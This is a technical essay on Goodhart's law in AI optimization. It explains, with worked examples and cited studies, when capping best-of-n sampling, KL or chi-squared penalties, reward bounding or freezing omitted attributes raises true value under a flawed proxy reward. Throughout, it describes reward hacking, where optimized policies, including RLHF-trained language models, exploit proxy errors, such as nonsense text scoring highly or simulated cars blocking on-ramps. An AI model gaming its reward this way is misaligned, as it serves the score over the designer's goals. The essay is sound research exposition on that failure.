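# When Restricting an Optimizer Raises True Value under a Misspecified Objective

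## Proxy objectives, true value and the ways to restrict an optimizer

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the option or behaviour with the highest score on some objective. Examples include a training algorithm that adjusts a language model, a planner that steers a robot, and a program that ranks candidate answers and returns the top one. The designer usually cannot write down what they want as a formula or measure it on demand, so they supply a substitute score, called the proxy. The true value is the standard the designer cares about. An objective is misspecified when the proxy and the true value disagree about which behaviour is better. A more thorough search for high proxy scores can then lower true value, and an optimizer restricted by a penalty, a constraint, a cap on effort or a shorter list of options can achieve higher true value than an unrestricted one.

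Proxies are hard to avoid in training language models because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define algorithmically (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, which reduces many context-dependent values to one number. Training on AI feedback replaces the people with another model, whose blind spots affect the score. Training on checkable rewards uses a unit test or an answer checker, which is objective but narrow, since a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound derivation. Proxies also diverge from true value in everyday engineering. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system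 in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary.

The general observation is Goodhart's law, usually worded today as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control, in what he later called a "jocular footnote" (*Whither Now?*, 1997). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since sorted the ways this happens into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

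In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that a proxy is rarely safe however hard it is optimized. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise the expected proxy score while lowering expected true value. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or not, but hackable if it can randomize. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so switching to cleaning only the attic, half the time, raises the proxy score to 0.5 and lowers the true value to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that,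 over the set of all randomized behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true value does or if one of the two is constant. They leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimization.

### Policies, distances and regret

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. The base policy is the trusted policy that optimization starts from, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. J(π) denotes the expected true value of a policy π.

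Where a policy acts over many steps, its value depends on where its actions lead. The occupancy measure records this: it is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the policy spends in each state taking each action. In symbols, with discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{state s and action a at step t} ],

and expected true value is the sum of μ(s, a) times the true reward R(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies can choose nearly the same actions in each state and still have very different occupancy measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the case of a simulated insulin controller that doses slightly less than the base policy at each step and takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt the distinction disappears.

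KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π_base, it is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical. If π keeps only a subset of outputs that had a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base policy, without changing their relative proportions, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

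The regret of a policy π is J(π\*) − J(π), the true value it loses relative to some better policy π\*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to judge methods for choosing among a language model's responses when the designer has a reward model but does not know the true reward. The designer therefore cannot compute regret during optimization, but a theorist can bound it and an experimenter can estimate it with a stand-in for true value.

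### Best-of-n and its distance from the base policy

The simplest optimizer in this literature is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At n = 1 it is the base policy, and optimization pressure increases with n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n on language models, using a larger "gold" reward model to represent true value. They saw the gold score rise and then fall, and they call the range where it falls overoptimization.

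The distance best-of-n travels has a neat formula. Replace each output's proxy score by its rank among all outputs, expressed as a number u between 0 and 1. Under the base policy u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u under that density. The average of log u there is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

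The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most always choose the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so rare that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, which is normal for long texts and moderate n.

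### A worked example: one glitch in a thousand

Suppose each option has a true value V drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals V, except that one option in 1,000 is a glitch that scores 10 whatever its V. The optimizer runs best-of-n on the proxy.

Best-of-n returns the option with the highest V if the n draws include no glitch. Otherwise it returns a glitch, since an ordinary option almost never reaches 10. A glitch has an expected V of 0, so the expected true value of the returned option is the chance of drawing no glitch, 0.999ⁿ, times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, computed by numerical integration.

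| n | Chance of no glitch | Expected maximum of n draws | Expected true value | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 1.19 | 7.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.85 | 0.0002 | 10.00 |

True value peaks at about 2.28, near n = 130, and then falls almost to zero, while the proxy score keeps rising. Capping n at 100 nearly doubles true value compared with n = 1,000. True value falls because the expected maximum grows only roughly as √(2 log n), so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before, while the chance of avoiding every glitch shrinks exponentially.

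Without the glitch, the proxy equals V for every option, and expected true value is given by the third column (1.54, 2.51, 3.24, 3.85). Any limit on n now lowers that value. The cap at 100, which looked prudent with the glitch, yields 0.73 less than n = 1,000 and 1.34 less than n = 10,000.

Ordinary checks on the proxy would hardly distinguish the two cases. Across options drawn from the base policy, the glitchy proxy correlates with true value at about 0.95, and a designer who inspected 100 random options would miss the glitch nine times in ten. The cap is for a designer who doesn't know where the error is, since one who knew that a score of exactly 10 meant a glitch would discard those options and not need a cap.

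The KL formula also becomes inaccurate here. At n = 1,000 it gives 5.91 nats, close to the exact divergence of 5.88. At n = 10,000 it gives 8.2 nats, but the exact divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 (with ties between glitches broken at random), because best-of-n returns a random glitch nearly every time. Almost all the damage from n = 1,000 onwards occurs while the exact divergence rises by about one more nat.

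### Which errors, and how strong a restriction

The question is which kinds of proxy error and which strengths of restriction allow a restricted optimizer to achieve a higher J than both full optimization of the proxy and the base policy.

Both comparisons matter because a cap can beat full optimization without beating the base policy, or the reverse. In the glitch example, full optimization and the base policy are both worth 0, and every n in between beats them. Without the glitch, every n above 1 beats the base policy, but true value keeps rising with n, so no cap beats full optimization. Suppose instead that one option in ten is a glitch and that glitches have a true value of −6. The base policy is then worth −0.6, best-of-2 is worth −0.68, and the value keeps falling toward −6 as n grows. Any cap improves on full optimization, but the designer would do best to use the base policy and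 not optimize the proxy at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy achieves less true value than the base policy. Their starkest example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy, modelled on human driving, had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands). Unrestricted training on the proxy taught the cars to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could run freely, and the true reward fell to −57.38. Adding a well-chosen penalty on departures from the base policy's occupancy measure gave a true reward of −1.15, close to the −0.93 achieved by training on the true reward.

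A proxy's errors do harm when they affect options that optimization makes more likely. These errors can be rare, like the glitch, or lie close to the base policy's ordinary behaviour. Their size alone is a poor guide to the harm they do. Wahi points out that a proxy that overrates every option by the same constant does no harm under best-of-n, however large the constant, because the ranking is unchanged. The same holds for any distortion that preserves the ranking.

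Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true value can change as optimization pressure grows: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. They call the point beyond which more pressure lowers true value the hacking threshold. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too strong, because true value can turn twice. If one option in 100 is a glitch that scores 10 and is worth 0 on average, and one in 10,000 scores 20 and is worth 5, true value rises to about 1.5 near n = 25, falls to about 0.25 near n = 400, and then climbs towards 5. Cutting the normal distribution off at ±6 to keep values bounded makes no visible difference. A designer who finds one peak therefore cannot conclude that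 it is the highest without knowing more about the error.

The right strength of restriction can also depend heavily on the details of the proxy's error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions with right and wrong answers, where the proxy scores for right answers and for wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of samples, n, and eventually falls. The crossover comes at roughly n = exp(g²/2d²), where g is the gap between the two averages and d is the difference between the two standard deviations. With g = 1, that is about 7 samples when d = 0.5 and about 3,000 when d = 0.25.

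Capping n is only one way to restrict an optimizer. The main kinds of restriction differ in what the designer limits and in the quantity that sets their strength.

| Restriction | What sets its strength |
|---|---|
| Stopping early, or planning over a shorter horizon | Number of training steps, or of future steps that count |
| Penalty for departing from the base policy | Weight on the KL or chi-squared divergence |
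| Weaker selection among sampled options | The number n, or the amount of chance left in the choice |
| Pessimism about uncertain rewards | How far the score drops where data are thin |
| Smaller choice set | Which actions or outputs the designer removes |
| Constraints and side-effect penalties | The limit on a cost, or the weight on changes to the surroundings |

The measures of strength in the right-hand column share no common scale. Even KL divergence is not comparable across methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it. They note that a policy can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A limit of 6 nats that is sensible for one method may be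 far too tight or too loose for another.

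## Random errors in the proxy: why the tails matter

The simplest flawed proxy gives each option a score U = V + X, where V is the option's true value and X is random error. We assume for now that X is independent of V, so the proxy is as likely to overrate a good option as a bad one. The case for restricting the optimizer then depends mainly on the tail of X's distribution, meaning how often X takes extreme values.

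### Normal errors

Let V and X both be normal with mean 0. Given a score u, the density of the true value v is proportional to

exp( −v² / 2Var(V) − (u − v)² / 2Var(X) ).

This is a normal curve in v, so its mean lies where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative. Even if the error has nine times the variance of V, each extra point of score raises expected true value by 0.1 points. With both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half, and best-of-n gives the following results.

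| n | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

A designer who sees a score of 4.58 gets only 2.29 in true value, because selecting for a high U also selects for a high X. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this regressional Goodhart and treats it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is a reason to discount the score but not to stop optimizing. Here, capping n at 100 lowers true value by 0.52 compared with n = 1,000, and every other restriction on selection also lowers it.

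*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, since the designer can use Bayes' rule to replace each score with the expected true value given that score. If every option has the same error variance, this correction leaves the ranking, and therefore the decision, unchanged. The correction matters when the proxy measures some options less precisely than others. With Var(V) = 1, a score of 4 with error variance 3 implies an expected true value of 1, while a score of 3 with error variance 1 implies 1.5, so the designer should choose the option with the lower score.

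### Three kinds of tail

When two options have the same very high score but one is truly better by one unit, the better option needed one unit less error to reach that score: x − 1 instead of x. If the error is normal with variance 1, the smaller error is more likely by a factor of exp(x − ½), which is about 12 at x = 3 and over 13,000 at x = 10, so the better option's advantage grows with the score. If the error is exponential, the factor is the same at every x. If the error's density falls as a power of x, say x⁻⁴, the factor shrinks towards 1 (it is 1.52 at x = 10 and 1.04 at x = 100), so an extreme score is almost no evidence of true value.

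*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-n when V is bounded and the error is independent. As n grows, the distribution of V among selected options approaches its base distribution reweighted by exp(λV), where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density eventually falls. True value approaches its maximum for normal errors, where λ is infinite, and levels off below the maximum for exponential-type errors, where λ is positive and finite. For power-law, Student's t and log-normal errors, λ is zero and true value returns to the base policy's average.

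*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through several of these cases for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table below uses that setting, with an error standard deviation of 0.1 in each column, and shows the expected true value of the options selected on the proxy. Without selection, the expected true value is 0.50.

| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (chance of exceeding x falls as x⁻³) |
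|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The three proxies, with normal, exponential, and power-law error, each have a correlation of about 0.94 with true value, and they perform about equally well when the designer keeps the top 10%. If selection is stricter than that, capping it lowers true value under normal error and makes no difference under exponential error. Under power-law error a cap is essential, because true value peaks at about 0.91 when the designer keeps the top 9%.

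As a rule of thumb for power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true value. At ρ = 0.9 that means keeping at least about half of the options, and selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. The rule looks too cautious. Following it in the power-law column would mean stopping at the top 35%, where true value is 0.82.

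The tail of V matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true value has a power-law tail thicker than the error's, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options tends to 1. Options with very high scores then mostly have exceptional true value, and a cap would discard them.

A heavy tail can also be too far out to matter at realistic n. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 samples, true value clearly declined at every correlation they tried when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are still formally heavy-tailed, but true value rose throughout. So even if true value rises up to n = 512, we can't conclude that it will still be rising at n = 10,000.

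### Catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually restricts the policy with a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward. They call the distribution of a random variable U heavy-tailed if, as t grows, P(U > t) eventually exceeds every exponential decay, however slow. They prove that when the distribution of proxy scores is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

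The construction takes the outputs that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Those outputs score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most roughly

(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the cost approaches a positive constant, and with a normal tail, it grows.

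Suppose the base policy's scores have P(U > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, so their average is 1.5. A policy that gives outputs scoring above 1,000 a total probability of 1% raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. A policy that gives outputs scoring above a million a total probability of 1 in 100,000 raises it by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

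True value hardly moves under such a policy if V is light-tailed. When V is normal with variance 1 under the base policy, a policy 0.0003 nats from the base policy can raise the average of V by at most 0.024. The proxy score can grow without limit while true value stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing the weight on the penalty does not help, since no finite weight gives the penalized objective a maximum. The result also applies to language models because each generated token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy.

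The theorem shows that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. The outputs favoured by the second policy above had a total probability of one in 10¹⁸ under the base policy, so a policy trained on its own samples would probably never produce one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think proxy reward and KL would more likely both grow, which leaves room for true value to grow too.

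With light-tailed, independent error the conclusion reverses. For a penalty weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and under independence the second part has no effect on the distribution of V. If V is standard normal, its expected value under the optimal policy is 1/β whatever the size of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided V has no upper bound. The error only increases the KL divergence from the base policy. At β = 0.5, an error of variance 1 raises the divergence from 2 nats to 4, while expected true value stays at 2. The argument requires an optimal policy to exist, and if the error has an exponential tail, none exists once β falls below the scale of the error.

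The same division appears for an optimizer that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and V's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the base average as t rises. Their proof splits V's possible values into ranges. Moderate values keep their original proportions because the error's tail is nearly flat across them, and very large positive or negative values are too rare to affect the average. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, expected true value rises without limit.

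Best-of-n cannot reach the extreme policies in the KL theorem, because n limits how far it can move from the base policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of a score above x falls like exp(−x^θ), the expected score under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). This bound applies only to the proxy score, so true value can still fall back to the base average, as in the power-law column above.

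### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses sampled from a Llama 7B chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

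Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but its probability under that model was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by only 0.026, far less than ordinary selection achieves at the same KL divergence.

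These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models tested, but they don't establish that optimizing either model is safe. The tests measured U, and a light-tailed U suggests that the error is light-tailed but doesn't show whether it is independent of V. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Zhang and colleagues describe a later search against a newer reward model that found nonsensical text with abnormally high scores. Using 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) shows that gold scores, which stand in for true value, depart from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

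Zhang and colleagues also created a heavy tail to test its effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and raised the absolute value of each score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. Powers above 1 make the extremes far larger without changing the ranking of responses. A stronger reward model provided the gold-standard score. When the tail was heavy, training with a KL penalty made the gold score rise and then collapse while the proxy score kept climbing. Penalties that punish large probability ratios more severely than KL does, including a close relative of chi-squared divergence, mostly avoided the collapse.

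### When the error depends on true value

Independent normal error cannot produce the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. They conclude that either the error has another distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. Gui and colleagues extend the argument to any independent error whose log-density is concave, a class that includes normal, exponential and uniform errors. With such errors, true value never falls as n increases. An observed decline therefore means that the error depends on V or that its log-density is not concave.

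That other shape need not be heavy-tailed. Suppose the earlier glitch scores V + 10 instead of a flat 10, so that the error is independent of V and bounded, with the lightest possible tail. True value under best-of-n still peaks near n = 130, but it now falls only to about 0.9 near n = 2,500. It regains its peak at around n = 55,000, when the draws include enough glitches for selection among them to find one with high V. With light tails true value eventually recovers, but a designer limited to 5,000 samples still needs a cap.

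Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the more likely explanation for the declines because the tails they measured were light, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The other three kinds of Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy describe ways dependence can arise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches options unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. The proxy may be too simple a model, adequate only within the range of the original data, or the relationship between the proxy and true value may change, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect this kind of Goodhart to account for most of the decline in their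 gold scores. Limits on optimization suit this kind best because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, typical outputs avoid it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimizer changes something that is correlated with true value but does not produce it. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises the score without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant's clearest example is a teacher who alters students' grades. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues doubted that the GPT-3-era models in their experiments were capable enough to do this.

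Dependence doesn't always produce a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and X be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When V has the larger variance, expected true value among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

so it still rises with the threshold. The correlation between proxy and true value among those options falls to zero all the same. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, and it means that a weakening correlation among the top-scoring options is not enough reason to stop. Under joint normality the relation between V and U is a straight line. If the slope is negative, the proxy is negatively correlated with true value from the start and a small sample would show it. A rise followed by a fall requires a more complicated dependence.

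One such dependence is an error whose spread varies with true value. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but has a larger variance for some values of V, best-of-n eventually selects the options with the largest error variance, regardless of their true value. At extreme scores, a wider spread matters more than a higher average. In some of their simulations, the worst options had the noisiest scores, and true value fell below that of random selection. In one failing case, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%. In the model of Yano and colleagues, a wider spread of scores among wrong answers has the same effect. Best-of-2 still improves accuracy in that model whenever right answers score higher on average, so a trial with two samples would not reveal the problem.

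Kwa and colleagues offer a smaller example in which the error averages zero at every level of V. Let V be normal with variance 1, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. They say expected true value approaches 0 as selection gets stricter, but the limit is 1, because the noise within that band is normal and stricter selection continues to favour higher V there. The example still supports their point, since expected true value would grow without limit if the error were normal and independent of V. Expected true value reaches about 0.74 at a threshold near 1 and drops to about 0.32 near 4 before rising towards its limit.

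When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on V, optimizing the proxy can drive true value towards minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, because its tail is thicker where V is worse. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value is never negative, large errors go with low true value, and expected true value falls to zero roughly as m^−(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the error's power law. A larger b means a lighter tail, so a lighter tail does harm sooner in this example, and the weight of the tail is not enough to judge the danger once the error depends on V.

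These failures seem uncommon on real data when n is modest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. They found few declines in true value caused by the highest-scoring responses, and all of them were in code generation.

### Bounding the reward

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats can raise the expected score by at most √(d/2), which is 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes subtracting a reference response's score from a response's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88 and a lead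 of 10 gives 0.99995, so increasing the lead from 2 to 10 adds little reward.

The squashing must apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues warn that if a bounded function is applied to the average score instead, a few enormous scores can saturate the reward while adding almost no KL divergence, and the KL penalty then pulls the rest of the policy back to the base policy.

A sigmoid preserves the ranking of scores, so it doesn't change which option best-of-n picks. Clipping can change the pick because it creates ties. In the power-law example, if we clip scores at the level that 9% of them exceed and break ties at random, true value stays at about 0.91 however large n becomes. Clipping the original glitch proxy at 4 barely helps, because glitches outnumber genuine options above 4 by about 30 to 1, and true value at large n is only 0.13.

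Bounding a reward can introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward removes the incentive to account for huge gains or losses. The shape of the distribution also still matters when the reward is bounded. For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum and "light tail" to mean that such responses are exponentially rare.

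## Omitted values and limited information about preferences

A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves something out. A ranking system that counts only clicks gives no weight to readers' wellbeing, and this error does not average out across options as random noise does. If content that attracts clicks competes for space on a page with content that improves wellbeing, maximizing clicks will keep displacing the content that improves wellbeing.

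### A model of omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) represent the state of the world, s, as a list of numbers called attributes. The designer's true value U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the optimizer changes the state until the proxy is as high as possible.

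If this process settles at a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the score.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. True value is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has x = y = 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25.

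Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A designer who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, ends up worse off. One who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, gains slightly, but a limit on optimization would still help. Suppose the optimizer uses up spare resources before it takes any from beauty. Happiness then rises from 2 to 4 while beauty stays at 2, so true value rises from 4 to 6. Raising happiness by the last quarter-point reduces beauty to 0, and true value falls to 4.25.

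### When the loss has no limit

The floor of 0 on beauty limits the damage in this example. If the floor were −10, full optimization would end at a true value of −5.7, and with a floor of −100 it would end at −95.7. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, so it cannot make up for the lost beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a general condition for this: for every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. The condition holds if and only if every proxy that omits an attribute can do unlimited harm, meaning that full optimization pushes true value down to any chosen level once the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

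Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of cost, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). If U and C are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, the condition holds when each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum.

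Without diminishing returns, an omission can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy includes only y. Moving one unit from x to y raises true value by 1, so fully optimizing the proxy also maximizes true value, and a lower floor for x improves the result. Under the same constraint, optimizing a proxy that included only x would reduce true value without limit.

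Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. First, it does not establish that optimization does harm at the floors that actually apply, as the start from (2, 2) illustrates. Second, it excludes any true value with a lower bound, although optimization can reduce such a value in much the same way. For example, passing x + y through a sigmoid changes neither the ranking of states nor the outcome of optimization, but the condition no longer holds. Neth proposes a condition called Balance, based on the idea that the best feasible states do not have every omitted attribute at its floor. Balance implies that full optimization misses the best state, but not that it ends with lower true value than it started with.

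Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, with the sum of their squares at most 100. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, true value rises at first and then falls. They say the example meets the conditions of their theorem, but the loss is limited. The sum of squares rises as an attribute falls below zero, so the optimizer gains nothing by pushing diversity or wellbeing below zero. Fully optimizing the proxy gives a true value of 14.1, while the best possible is 20.

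### Freezing omitted attributes or updating the proxy

One remedy is to forbid the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy equals true value with those attributes held at their current levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the happiness example, an optimizer that starts at (3, 3) and cannot change beauty reaches (3.58, 3), worth 6.58, which is close to the best possible 6.64. From (2, 2) it reaches a value of 6. This remedy is difficult to apply because the omitted attributes are numerous and nobody has listed them. Penalties on side effects are an indirect way to attempt it.

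The other remedy is to let a human watch the state and replace the proxy at regular intervals. This is useless against a worst-case optimizer, which could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the human can do no better than switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. They prove that if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small move that raises the proxy also raises true value.

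Suppose the state is (4, 2), worth 6. Beauty's sensitivity is four times that of happiness, so the human names beauty. As the optimizer trades happiness for beauty, true value rises to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), where the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop it. If the human does nothing, true value falls back to 6 at (2, 4) and then to 4.25 at (0, 4.25). The guarantee therefore requires that the optimizer change the world slowly compared with how often the human checks, and that it not obstruct the human's updates.

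Combining the two remedies can reach the best state when U is concave and C is convex. At each check, the human names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the others fixed. The combination requires the assumptions of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each set is hard to satisfy in practice.

### Naming every attribute

The remedies also assume that the human weighs the named attributes correctly against one another. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute but make the wrong trade-offs. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded. Every state on its Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, is then the only maximum of some such proxy. In their restaurant example, a proxy that increases with both the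 number of meals served and customer satisfaction can still be highest where satisfaction is as low as possible.

The size of the error matters greatly, however. In the happiness example, optimizing the proxy 2x + y gives a true value of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. The weight on happiness has to reach 19 before full optimization leaves no beauty and does as much harm as omitting beauty from the proxy.

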